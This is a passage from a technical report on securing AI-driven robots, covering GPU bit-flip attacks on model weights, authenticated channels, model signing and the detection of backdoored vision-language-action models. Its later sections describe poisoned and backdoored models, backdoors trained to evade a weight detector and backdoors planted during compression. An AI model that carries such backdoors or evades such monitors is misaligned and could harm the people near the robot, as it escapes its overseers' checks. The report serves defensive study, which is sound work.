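The usual defence is error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra bits to find and repair errors. Nvidia's workstation cards appear to use one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. If one bit in such a block is wrong, the card repairs it. If two are wrong, the card detects the error but cannot repair it, and stops. Three wrong bits can look like a single error, and the card then changes a fourth, correct bit and carries on.

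ECC would probably stop Gao and colleagues' three flips on OpenVLA. Each block holds 16 weights of an 8-bit model, and the card would repair all three flips unless two of them were in the same block. On the A6000, ECC takes up about 6% of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3–10%, so some owners leave it off. The cloud provider that the GPUThor team used did not let its customers turn on ECC.

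GPUThor was the first attack on graphics cards to get past ECC, which had stopped all the earlier ones. The team tested this only on their own A6000, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes the result as covering all four types of card. In four memory banks, they caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not repair, about one an hour. They also caused one error that the card miscorrected, leaving wrong data without any warning.

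Each detected error shuts down every program on the card until someone resets it. Lin and colleagues estimate that these shutdowns would add up to about 5.5 hours of lost time a day in a cloud data centre. A robot that depends on the card would lose its controller each time, even if no wrong weight affected the arm's movements.

They also used both kinds of error to take over the host computer. After a detected error, the card keeps working with the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds, which was long enough to gain control if the IOMMU was off. The silent error worked even with the IOMMU on. The attack took less than two minutes after about four days of preparation.

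Nvidia responded in August 2026 with new guidance but no complete fix, because the weakness is in the hardware. OSG (2026), which provides shared computing for research, summarises the advice as using ECC with the IOMMU, watching for unusual numbers of memory errors, and reviewing who shares each card. ECC alone is no longer a complete defence. The IOMMU guards the host's memory, so it would not by itself keep an attacker away from weights in the card's own memory. Stronger protection would need more powerful error correction, or memory that counts how often a program opens each row and refreshes the neighbouring rows before their bits flip.

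### Checksums and selective protection

Software can also check the weights while the model runs. Gao and colleagues estimate that one check byte for every eight bytes of weights would add about 0.9 GB to an 8-bit model with 7 billion parameters, and that the repeated checks would take extra time. A simple checksum can detect a change but can't correct it, so the server then has to reload the weights from a clean copy. If the server checked every ten seconds, the robot could act on altered weights for up to ten seconds before the change was detected.

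Protecting only the most sensitive weights would take fewer resources. The flips that did the most damage to OpenVLA were concentrated in layer 1 of its language model and in the action head, which outputs the movements. Gao and colleagues tested this defence by forbidding the attacker to change certain weights and letting the attacker search again among the rest. The table gives the number of flips that seriously disrupted the model's individual replies and the success rate over whole simulated tasks, which was 90% without an attack.

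| Protected weights | Share of all weights | Flips that disrupted single replies | Task success after 3 flips | Task success after 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3 | 0% | Not tested |
| Action head | 2.3% | 3 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Random selection | 3.0% | Not tested | 10% | Not tested |
| Layer 1 | 3.1% | Not tested | 80% | 60% |
| Layer 1 and action head | 5.3% | 100 | Not tested | Not tested |
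| First six layers | 20.6% | 100 | Not tested | Not tested |

Protecting 3.1% of the weights kept the robot working in most attempts even after 100 flips, and protecting 5.3% raised the number of flips needed to disrupt single replies from 3 to 100. Which weights are protected matters more than how many. Protecting only the action head made no difference, because the attacker targeted layer 1 instead, and protecting a random 3.0% of the weights hardly helped.

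The defence failed on π0. When 14% of the part that produces its movements was protected, the attack changed other weights instead. Models of this kind may need most of their weights protected, although an attacker also has to flip many more bits.

The tests assume that nobody can change a protected weight, but a real checksum or ECC would only approximate that protection. The choice of weights is also based on one kind of attack. FlipVLA alters the part of OpenVLA-OFT that passes image information to the language model, which comes before layer 1 and the action head. Protecting only the recommended 5.3% would leave every weight that FlipVLA changes unprotected.

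## Protecting the channel and proving identity

A robot with intact model weights can still do harm if it takes commands from an unauthorized sender. The Raven II accepted forged packets, and LeRobot's policy server answered any machine that could reach it, because neither checked the identity of the machine it was communicating with. TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, has a mutual authentication mode that fixes this by requiring both sides to prove their identity. On a bank's website, normally only the server presents a certificate, and the customer types a password. A robot can prove its identity with its own secret key and certificate.

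### Setting up the connection

With TLS 1.3, the current version, a kitchen robot and its policy server would connect like this:

1. The robot sends a random number and its half of a key exchange.
2. The server returns its own half, its certificate and a signature over the conversation so far. The robot checks that an authority it trusts issued the certificate, that the certificate names the right server and hasn't expired, and that the signature is valid.
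3. The robot sends its own certificate and signature, made with a private key that no other robot has. The server looks up which robot this is and what it may do.
4. Both sides compute session keys from the two halves, with a separate key for each direction.
5. Every later message has an integrity tag and a sequence number. The robot's own software has to add an expiry time, because TLS has no notion of when a movement stops being safe.

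The key exchange lets two machines agree on a secret while an eavesdropper records everything they send. In its oldest form, the robot picks a secret number $a$, the server picks a secret number $b$, and both know a base $g$ and a prime number $p$:

$$(g^a)^b = (g^b)^a = g^{ab} \pmod p$$

Suppose $g = 5$, $p = 23$, $a = 3$ and $b = 7$. The robot sends 10, which is the remainder when $5^3$ is divided by 23, and the server sends 17, the remainder for $5^7$. The robot then computes $17^3$, the server computes $10^7$, and both get a remainder of 14 when they divide by 23. An eavesdropper sees 10 and 17 but not the secret numbers $a$ and $b$. With a prime this small, anyone could find them by trying every possibility, so real systems use enormous numbers, or points on an elliptic curve, which give the same security with much shorter keys.

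Without the signatures in steps 2 and 3, a man in the middle could agree on one secret with the robot and another with the server during the exchange, then read and alter everything the two send each other.

### A genuine command ten seconds late

Suppose a server tells a warehouse robot to move forward one metre, and the aisle is clear. An attacker on the network records the message. The attacker can't read it but sees the robot roll forward when it arrives. Ten seconds later, when a worker is kneeling in the aisle, the attacker sends the recording. Its authentication tag is still valid because the message hasn't changed.

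Within a single TLS connection the copy would fail, since both ends count the messages and use the count in the encryption. But TLS often ends at a gateway in the data centre or at a program that stores messages and passes them on. Beyond that point, the command needs its own protection:

$$\text{tag} = \mathrm{MAC}_k(\text{robot} \,\|\, \text{session} \,\|\, n \,\|\, T \,\|\, \text{command})$$

Here $n$ is the sequence number and $T$ is the expiry time. The robot moves only if the tag is correct, the robot and session identifiers match its own, $n$ is higher than the last number it accepted, and $T$ has not passed.

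| What the attacker does | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Sends a second copy of a command the robot has already carried out | Sequence number |
| Holds back the only copy and delivers it ten seconds late | Expiry time |
| Replays an old command after a restart has reset the count | Session identifier |
| Sends one robot's command to another robot | Robot identifier |
| Changes one metre to three | Integrity tag |

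In the warehouse, the sequence number stops the replay. If the attacker had blocked the original message, the robot would never have received that number, and only the expiry time would protect the worker.

An expiry time written by the server works only if the server's and robot's clocks agree, and an attacker who can feed the robot a false time can make an old command look fresh. A robot that requests each chunk can avoid this problem by timing the reply from its own request, but the time limit must allow for ordinary delays. A cloud service reached over 4G can take about 273 milliseconds to reply, so a limit of 280 milliseconds would reject many legitimate messages, and a limit of 500 would give an attacker some time to act.

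### What a protected connection lets through

TLS protects messages only in transit between two machines, so an intruder on the policy server can still send harmful chunks with valid tags. Gong and colleagues describe a related case in which a compromised cloud service influences the model's decisions by changing the information it receives.

Malware that controls the owner's phone app can also send instructions from the owner's account over the owner's connection. Asking for a fingerprint before risky actions would help a little, but malware with enough control of the phone could wait for the owner to approve a request and change it without showing the change on the screen.

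An attacker can also alter a camera image before the robot encrypts it. Nagaraja and colleagues cite a demonstrated attack on MIPI CSI, a common interface between a camera and a computer, in which added hardware changes the image on the wire. The attacker needs no software privileges on the robot. The robot would encrypt the altered image and send it with a valid tag.

Apps usually log in once and then send a token with each request. Anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it. A server can tie the token to a private key on the phone and require a fresh signature from that key, which makes a copied token useless by itself. This would not have helped with the DJI vacuums, because nobody had copied the token used in that case.

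Finally, the channel delivers an owner's dangerous request, or a photograph of a sign containing a prompt injection, just as it would any other message.

### Permissions for each robot and each user

Once a server knows who is connecting, it still has to limit what they can do. The Shark vacuums had separate certificates, and that achieved little because each certificate allowed its holder to command other vacuums. A sensible rule for a kitchen robot gives every party the least it needs:

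| Who connects | What it may do | What the robot or service refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's phone | Give instructions, view the camera, stop the robot | Access to anyone else's robot |
| The policy server | Receive images and return movements | Changes to software or settings |
| The update server | Deliver signed software | Movement commands, camera access |
| A repair technician | Read fault records for one afternoon | Any access the next day |

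With this division, an intruder on the policy server could still move the arms of all the robots it serves, but couldn't install software that stays on the robots after the company has cleaned the server.

ROS 2 can enforce a similar division among the programs inside a robot. It sends messages using the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a communication standard with optional security. *Robot Operating System 2* (2022) describes access rules that let an authenticated program discover only approved partners and use only approved network interfaces. The rules can also cover individual channels, so the camera program could publish images but not wheel commands.

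### Storing and cancelling keys

A private key stored in an ordinary file is easy to copy. *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy* (DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar, 2019) describes two attacks that exploited this kind of weakness in ROS 2. One used a process that spied on the encryption library, and the other altered the configuration file that records where the sensitive data is. The security standard assumed that the operating system was sound and included no ongoing check of that assumption.

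A security chip offers better protection. The chip creates the key and signs with it on request, and the key never leaves the chip. This makes the key much harder to extract by taking the robot apart, and malware can't copy it. Malware can still use the chip to sign for as long as it runs on the robot, which is a smaller but not trivial problem.

These chips have bugs too. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that on December 2, 2026, Anthropic's security researchers showed that its Claude models had found a flaw in Caliptra, an open-source security chip design. The flaw now has a patch. Robot makers need a way to deliver such patches to robots they have already sold, where the hardware allows it.

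Keys also need to stop working when an owner sells a robot, a thief takes one, or an employee leaves with a laptop full of credentials. The maker can publish a list of cancelled certificates or issue certificates that last only a day. Short-lived certificates limit the damage without a list, but a robot that has been offline for a week needs another way to prove its identity before it can get a new certificate.

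Cancelling a certificate doesn't necessarily end an open connection. TLS checks certificates when the connection starts, and a policy server might keep that connection open for weeks. The server has to close any session opened with the cancelled certificate, or make every robot reconnect at intervals.

### Records that an intruder can't quietly rewrite

Nagaraja and colleagues found no signed records at any crossing in the architecture they examined. One remedy is a log in which each entry includes the hash of the one before:

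$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the new entry and $H$ is the hash function. If someone edits entry 500, its hash and every later hash change. The robot signs the latest hash every few seconds and sends it to a separate machine. Without that copy, an intruder could delete the last hour of entries and leave a shorter log that still looks consistent.

For the cup on the shelf, a log entry might hold the request number, the instruction, hashes of the images, the movements received and the movements carried out. If the server's log has the gripper at 0.4 and the robot's log has it at 1.0, something changed the chunk on the way. If both have 1.0, investigators should look at the server, the model and the images. Storing hashes avoids keeping a permanent video record of the kitchen, but investigators can use the hashes only if they can get the original images elsewhere.

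A signature shows which machine wrote a log entry and that nobody has edited it since. But an intruder who takes control of the robot can still write false entries from then on.

### Whether encryption is too slow for a robot

In 2015, Bonaci and colleagues doubted that a remote surgical robot could encrypt its whole video channel in real time. Arithmetic shows that encryption can add little overhead for a robot that receives action chunks.

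The eight-movement chunk for the cup lasts 400 milliseconds. If the camera images for one request total 200 kilobytes, a processor that encrypts a gigabyte a second needs 0.2 milliseconds to encrypt them, and the server needs about as long to decrypt them. That speed is modest for a processor with built-in instructions for the AES cipher. The chunk is only 224 bytes, and TLS adds 22 bytes to it, so encryption and decryption together take roughly 0.1% of the time the chunk covers. A processor twenty times slower would need only 4 milliseconds to encrypt the images.

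| Part of one cycle | Time |
|---|---|
| Movements in the chunk | 400 ms |
| Whole response of the 2025 Gemini Robotics system | about 250 ms |
| Average round trip to a cloud service | about 100 ms |
| Reply from a fast server on the same Wi-Fi 7 network | about 8 ms |
| Encrypting and decrypting the images, calculated | about 0.4 ms |

Starting the connection takes longer. The underlying network connection needs one round trip, and TLS 1.3 usually needs another before the robot can send its first request. At 100 milliseconds per round trip, setup takes 200 milliseconds. A robot that reconnected for every chunk would spend half of its 400 milliseconds on setup, and its engineers might well conclude that encryption is too slow. If the robot keeps the connection open, this delay occurs only once. Mutual authentication adds some computing and a few more bytes, but no further round trip before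 the first request.

The objection is stronger inside the robot. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* puts a walking robot's control channels at 100 to 1,000 messages a second, which leaves between 10 milliseconds and 1 millisecond for each message. DDS has a reliable mode, which resends lost messages, and a best-effort mode, which does not. According to the survey, security adds more overhead per message in reliable mode than in best-effort mode. On a 1,000-per-second channel, an added 0.4 milliseconds would take 40% of the time available.

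Engineers can work around this by keeping the fastest loop on a single controller, where no message crosses a network, or by configuring DDS to add integrity tags without encrypting. The second option suits joint commands, where forgery matters far more than secrecy. Leaving the internal channels open is the worst choice. The Go2, for example, ran programs from unauthenticated messages. The slowest messages matter more in testing than the average, because one late correction can make a walking robot stumble.

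### Flaws in ROS 2 security

ROS 2 includes features for proving identity and protecting messages, but developers have to switch them on. *Robot Operating System 2* lists digital signatures for identity, access rules, and encryption with AES-GCM, which also detects changes and protects against replay. A set of tools called SROS2 creates the keys and rules. *SROS2* (2022) notes that the system's complexity still leaves it prone to human error, for example when developers distribute the access-control files.

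Researchers have also found flaws in the design and in the underlying software. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* discusses a 2022 study in which Deng and colleagues found that a program could keep its access after the operator had cancelled its certificate. They also found a flaw in discovery, the process by which programs find one another. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) cites researchers who attacked the six leading implementations of DDS itself.

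| Problem | Published | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs in six DDS implementations | 2021 | Five suppliers issued fixes; the sixth had not responded when the US government published its advisory |
| Access that survives cancellation | 2022 | Partial: the Humble version of ROS 2 can read lists of cancelled certificates |
| Weakness in discovery | 2022 | Unclear |
| Spying on the encryption library, altered configuration file | 2019 | No single patch, because the design relies on a sound operating system |

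The fix for cancelled certificates is partial because the operator has to get the list of them to every program, and because a program's permissions are in a separate signed file. If the operator narrows a program's permissions but leaves its certificate valid, the program may still be able to present the old permissions file until that file expires.

Attackers can compromise a robot through its security tools. Gong and colleagues list a malicious version of an SROS2 package, which a developer would install to make the robot safer, as an example of an attack on the robot software supply chain.

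Despite these flaws, a robot is much harder to attack with ROS 2 security turned on. An attacker would need a valid certificate, a bug in the DDS software or existing access to the robot, rather than just a connection to the network.

### The cryptography announcements of December 2026

The protections above all assume that attackers can't break the underlying mathematics. That assumption weakened on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that tests of unreleased models at each company had revealed weaknesses in cryptographic methods that the internet relies on. The weaknesses are mathematical, so changing a particular program doesn't remove them. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They are moving their own systems to new standards in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now.

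The new standards are post-quantum algorithms, which run on ordinary computers but are meant to withstand attacks from quantum computers as well. ML-KEM replaces the key exchange and ML-DSA replaces the signatures. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the weaknesses do not affect these standards. NIST (2026), the US agency that issued them, assessed a separate Anthropic result on lattices, the mathematics underlying both algorithms, and remains confident in the standards.

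Analysts are still inferring which of the older algorithms are weak. On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to look for algorithms outside its approved lists. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". TLS connections use these curves very widely. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin also takes the advisory to mean that some curves are no longer strong enough, and notes that RSA, an older method, is still acceptable.

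Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance had already preferred a larger curve and long RSA keys, so the list would probably have looked the same without a new attack. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm from each family, so leaving one out doesn't mean it is insecure. The December 5 statement confirms that real weaknesses exist, but Hurst's point still holds, so a robot maker can't tell from the list which curve has failed.

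The statement also does not mean that criminals can now take over robots. US agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). None of the robot takeovers from 2024 to 2026 required breaking a sound cipher. A company whose server gives out other owners' keys should fix that before addressing possible weaknesses in elliptic-curve cryptography.

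### Robots that will still be at work in 2040

A factory arm bought in 2026 may still be in use in 2040, whereas a phone lasts a few years. How much the weaknesses of public-key cryptography matter for the arm depends on what the arm uses it for.

| Use | What an attacker who broke it could do | Can the maker replace it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on session keys | Record camera images now and read them later | Usually, with a software update |
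| Proving identity | Pose as the server and send movements | Usually, with new software and certificates |
| Checking that an update is genuine | Install malicious software on every robot of that model | Perhaps not, if the check is fixed in a chip |

Valsorda puts confidentiality first, because attackers can already store encrypted traffic to decrypt later, but says that post-quantum authentication has also become urgent. For most robots, authentication should arguably come first, because a forged update can move an arm. Bellovin points out that the NSA, unlike most people, has secrets to keep for 75 years. Old video of a kitchen may be embarrassing, and a recorded movement command is useless to an attacker years later if the robot checks sequence numbers and expiry times.

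NSA (2026) gives particular priority to the signatures on firmware, the built-in software of a device, and to the hardware that checks them. These may be "difficult or impossible to update after acquisition", and some equipment will need new hardware. The update that enables a robot to check post-quantum signatures must carry an older type of signature, since that is all the robot can verify. If attackers learn to forge the older type before this update is installed, the robot can't distinguish a genuine update from a malicious one, and someone may have to visit each machine.

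Larger RSA or elliptic-curve keys would at best delay an attack by a quantum computer, and NSA (2024) says they do not protect against one.

Post-quantum signatures are much larger than elliptic-curve ones. An elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes, while one from ML-DSA's middle setting takes 3,309. If the robot and the server each send one certificate and one further signature, their combined keys and signatures grow from about 320 bytes to about 17 kilobytes. Sending that much data at 10 megabits a second takes about 14 milliseconds, once per connection. The integrity tags on individual chunks stay the same size, so post-quantum TLS hardly affects a running robot. The extra data is a bigger problem for a small Bluetooth or motor controller with little memory, which is why the NSA tells buyers to ask for spare processing power and memory for future algorithms.

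Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the NSA's new suite of algorithms, CNSA 2.0, has a deadline of January 1, 2027 for US national security systems. The deadline could affect military robots, but it doesn't bind makers of household robots. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and five other companies also support a faster move. Even after a cloud provider upgrades its servers, old robots won't benefit until their own software supports the new algorithms.

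### What European law requires

Two European Union laws require much of this. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers most products that connect to a network or another device. It also covers remote processing that the manufacturer is responsible for and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. This would normally include a policy server run by the robot's maker.

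The main requirements of the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply from December 11, 2027. Products must use suitable controls, such as authentication, to prevent unauthorised access, and must protect data, commands, programs and settings from unauthorised changes. Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless the product is expected to be in use for less time. Where appropriate, security updates must install automatically by default, and users must be able to turn this off. According to the act, automatic updates may be unsuitable in industrial settings, where a restart mid-task could disrupt operations.

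One part has applied since September 11, 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notice within 72. This duty covers products already on the market. The design requirements apply to those products only if someone substantially modifies them after the 2027 date, so many robots now in homes and factories will never have to meet those requirements.

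The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from January 20, 2027. It covers industrial robot arms, but generally not household appliances such as robot vacuums. Under its heading "protection against corruption", connecting another device to the machine, or communicating with a remote one, must not lead to a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data from accidental or deliberate corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of interventions in that software, legitimate or not. Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard.

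A factory arm that goes on sale in spring 2027 will have to meet the machinery rules, but the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act will not yet apply. Neither law requires TLS or a particular signature algorithm, but the Cyber Resilience Act calls for "state of the art" mechanisms where a product encrypts data. After December 2026, a manufacturer may find it hard to argue that a new robot that cannot move to post-quantum cryptography meets that standard.

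## Verifying that the right weights are running

A robot can authenticate its policy server correctly and still receive harmful movement commands, because the server may have loaded the wrong weights. A company that trains a model for the kitchen robot can log who contributed each training recording, though this doesn't prove that the recordings are harmless. When training ends, the company can hash and sign the finished files. Anyone who downloads the files can then check that they haven't changed, and the policy server can check again as it loads them. After that, the robot's owner sees only the server's replies, unless hardware in the server provides evidence of what is running.

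Records of where data came from are most useful after something goes wrong. In the Open Source Security Foundation's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Mihai Maruseac describes a plan to sign both datasets and models and to record which data each model was trained on. If one contributor's recordings turned out to contain a trigger, a robot maker could look up every model trained on them. Maruseac also mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training by corrupting a checkpoint, a saved copy of a half-trained model from which training later restarted. Signing only the final file would not have exposed the tampering.

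### One changed byte

The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, although the two words differ by a single bit. Changing one byte in a 14-gigabyte model changes its hash just as much.

The company lists the hash of every file in the model and signs the list. In the example below, the hashes are invented and shortened to four characters, and someone has changed one byte in the second weight file.

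| File | Hash in the signed list | Hash the server computes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, part 1 | 9f3a | 9f3a |
| Weights, part 2 | 51c7 | e08b |
| Settings | 2d64 | 2d64 |
| Program code | b7f0 | b7f0 |

The server checks the signature on the list and then hashes the files. The hash of part 2 doesn't match the one in the list, so the server refuses to load the model. If the attacker also puts e08b in the list, the list's signature is no longer valid. The attacker could sign the altered list with another key, but the server accepts only signatures made with the company's key.

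The list has to cover the model's settings as well as its weights. A VLA's settings often include the scale that converts its output into physical distances, so an attacker who doubled that scale could double every movement without changing the weights. The server must also hash the same copy that it loads. If it checks a file and then reads it from the disk again, an attacker can swap the file between the two reads.

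A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes up 14 gigabytes. A processor that hashes one gigabyte a second would check it in 14 seconds. The server does this before the robot starts work, so the check does not delay the robot's movements.

### Who signs models

The main standard, OpenSSF Model Signing, works much like the table above. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that contains the hashes of all the model's files and one signature over the whole list. The standard works with any model format, and a company can sign with its existing certificates or keys.

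A company can also use Sigstore, which *Sentry* (2025) describes as combining a login, a digital signature and a public log of who signed what. The company doesn't have to guard a long-lived key, and if it watches the log, it could notice a signature in its name that it never made.

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. Maruseac said in July 2026 that Kaggle, another site for sharing models, creates a signature during upload and verifies it on its own servers. Software such as PyTorch, which many developers use to load models, did not yet check signatures automatically. Until it does, signatures offer protection only if someone runs the check or builds it into the policy server.

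A valid signature is also not enough, because anyone can sign a model. Maruseac notes that security researchers have uploaded malicious models to Hugging Face under names that resemble Meta's Llama. A careless user might accept such a model because its uploader's signature is valid, so the check has to specify who the signer should be.

The signing key needs protection too. VicOne's *How Robot AI Model Poisoning Turns Firmware Supply Chain Attacks* describes CVE-2026-1442, a flaw that let attackers obtain the keys protecting a robot's firmware packages. They could then build altered packages, including ones with a poisoned model, that passed the robot's checks. A robot that verifies updates with a public key doesn't have this weakness.

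### Reinstalling an old version

Suppose version 6 of the kitchen robot's model contains a backdoor, and the company replaces it with version 7. The signature on version 6 is still valid, so an attacker who can deliver files to the robot could reinstall that version, and the hashes would match.

The usual protection is a version number inside the signed list and a minimum version in protected hardware on the robot, which can only go up. The robot or server then loads a model only if

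$$\mathrm{Verify}(L, \sigma) = 1, \quad H(f_i) = h_i \text{ for every file } i, \quad v \ge v_{\min}$$

where $L$ is the list, $\sigma$ its signature, $f_i$ a file, $h_i$ its listed hash, $v$ the model's version and $v_{\min}$ the stored minimum. After a successful update, the minimum becomes 7, and the robot rejects version 6.

The robot should raise its minimum allowed version only after version 7 has started and passed a basic test. Otherwise, a faulty update could leave it with no model it is allowed to run. If version 7 later proves clumsier than version 5, which had no backdoor, the company can sign version 5's weights again as version 8.

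A minimum version doesn't help if an attacker blocks the update to version 7. To detect a blocked update, the robot needs a recent signed statement of which version is current, with an expiry date. Maruseac and colleagues left custom fields for later when they introduced their signature format in 2025, so a robot maker would have to build this protection into its own update system.

### Files that hold only numbers

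Some model files can run code as soon as a program opens them. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes formats that hold data in a fixed layout, such as Safetensors and GGUF, from formats that can also carry instructions that run, such as Pickle, the format behind the LeRobot flaw. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists eight ways of saving a model that can let an attacker hide code in the file, including tools for the widely used ONNX and HDF5 formats.

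Pickle files are still common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found Pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%). One of those repositories came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month.

Users who need such a file can scan it first or open it in a restricted mode that allows only approved operations. Both methods make mistakes. PickleScan, Hugging Face's scanner, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, and users may start to ignore so many false alarms. PickleBall, a restricted loader, blocked 51 of 252 harmless models. DITTO traces what a file's instructions would do without running the dangerous ones. It caught all 92 malicious models in the team's test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones.

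A file format that holds only numbers, such as Safetensors, avoids the problem, but a poisoned VLA stored in it still loads safely and then makes the robot drop cups. Some models also come with code in separate files, as OpenVLA's original release did, and a safe weight format doesn't make that code safe.

### A valid signature on a poisoned model

A signature shows only that a file has not changed since someone signed it. If a company unknowingly trained a model on poisoned recordings and then signed it, the signature would still be valid.

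A model can also be tampered with between signing and use. Many people run a compressed copy, with weights stored in 4 or 8 bits, often made by someone other than the original developer. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that a dishonest converter can plant a backdoor during compression and sign the result. That signature is as valid as an honest converter's, and the developer's signature doesn't cover the new file.

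The remedy is to repeat the compression from the signed original and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai looked at 198 popular repositories of compressed language models, and none recorded everything needed to do this. The format has no field for the compiler and processor settings, which affect how the computer rounds numbers. For four of the repositories, the team worked out the missing details and reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one type of processor, but only five on another. One compiler setting made the results identical on every platform they tested and hardly affected the model's quality.

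Accepting a copy whose weights are only close to the right ones would be risky. Liu and Tsai found that random changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights could go undetected among the differences between legitimate copies, and that a targeted change could pass their statistical test. In a model with 7 billion weights, 0.2% is 14 million, whereas Gao and colleagues flipped just three bits to stop OpenVLA from completing any task.

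### Searching the weights for a backdoor

If a signature can't show that a model is clean, its owner has to examine the model itself. IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, spent several years on this problem. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights, which is quick but works much less well on large models. The other, trigger inversion, works backwards to find an input that sets off bad behaviour. It was arguably more successful, but it needs far more computing.

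Both methods can flag an ordinary flaw as sabotage, because clean models also learn false shortcuts that behave like triggers. Four teams' detectors perfectly separated clean language models from poisoned ones when the triggers worked more than 95% of the time, but on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. An earlier test with question-answering models found only a small decline when triggers were less reliable. Unreliable backdoors are still dangerous in robots, because one that works one time in five can make a robot drop a pan of hot oil.

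An attacker who knows how a detector works can train the model to evade it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compared small language models with the clean model they came from and with several harmless variants of it. The method identified part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors without running the suspect model. Khilar then trained eight models with an added penalty for being detected by the method. It found the trigger in none, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

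Hiding a backdoor from a detector sometimes makes it weaker in other ways. In *CSO-LLM* (2026), attackers evaded a detector by using "fabulous magnificent" as the trigger in a model that judges whether a text is positive. Other positive words then set off the backdoor too, and a simple filter removed the trigger words from the input.

No test can certify that a downloaded model is free of backdoors, though a test may still catch cruder attacks. Khilar summarises proofs that someone who constructs the weights directly can, in certain kinds of network, hide a backdoor that no practical inspection would find. An attacker who can only add bad examples to the training data has less control, and there are arguments that backdoors planted this way can be found.

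### Watching for the trigger while the robot works

A monitor can instead detect the trigger when it appears. In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that a VLA's uncertainty normally varies across the camera image but becomes nearly uniform when a trigger is in view. When their monitor detects this pattern, it covers small patches of the image in turn. If covering one patch restores the normal variation, the monitor paints over that patch and gives the repaired image to the model.

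In simulation, the monitor caught 1,989 of 2,000 BadVLA attacks and all 2,000 INFUSE attacks, with no false alarms in 4,000 clean runs. On a real arm, a purple block cut success to 1 in 30 attempts on each of two tasks. With the monitor, the arm succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts on one task and 24 of 30 on the other, compared with 17 and 28 when the block was absent.

Three months later, *TMT* (2026) tested the same monitor and a new one on other backdoors. The new monitor learns how the model's internal values normally look and how they change from layer to layer. The researchers prepared both monitors with three simulated tasks and tested them on seven others. One of the attacks, GoBA, makes the robot pursue the attacker's chosen goal when a particular box is in view.

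| Backdoor | Effect of the trigger | TrustVLA: caught | TrustVLA: false alarms | TMT: caught | TMT: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | The task fails | 100% | 0.6% | 100% | 0.6% |
| GoBA | The robot pursues another goal | 18% | 50.9% | 83.4% | 8.6% |
| DropVLA | The gripper opens | 0.4% | 0.4% | 73.6% | 0% |

TrustVLA's near-perfect record did not extend to attacks it was not designed for, and the same may happen to TMT when someone else tests it. The DropVLA comparison is a little unfair, because the version tested combined a red dot with a trigger word, and Fu and colleagues claim protection only against visual triggers. They also trained BadVLA to evade their monitor, which still caught all 100 triggered runs, but they tested only two settings.

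Two older detection methods were too slow for the robot because they run the model repeatedly on altered copies of each image. TMT is fast enough but may warn too late. On DropVLA, its alarm came an average of 5.7 requests after the trigger appeared, and the robot could have dropped a cup by then.

Once a monitor has revealed a trigger, the owner can try to train the backdoor away. The TMT researchers trained a copy of each poisoned model to move the same way whether or not the trigger was in view. With the trigger present, the success rate rose from almost zero to between 92% and 96%. The training needs images that contain the trigger, so it can't remove a backdoor that nobody has discovered. Reese and colleagues still describe complete removal as an unsolved problem.

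### Evidence from the server's hardware

All these checks assume that the person checking has the weights. A robot's owner who uses someone else's cloud service does not, and a signature on a file says nothing about whether the service loaded that file. Attestation can fill this gap with evidence from a chip in the server. It usually works like this:

1. The owner's computer or the robot sends a random number, so that the server can't reuse an old answer.
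2. The chip has already hashed the software that started on the server. That software hashes the weights as it loads them.
3. The chip signs a report with its own private key:

$$\text{report} = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{chip}}\left(\text{random number} \,\|\, H(\text{software}) \,\|\, H(\text{weights}) \,\|\, H(\text{connection key})\right)$$

4. The robot checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hashes with the ones it expects.

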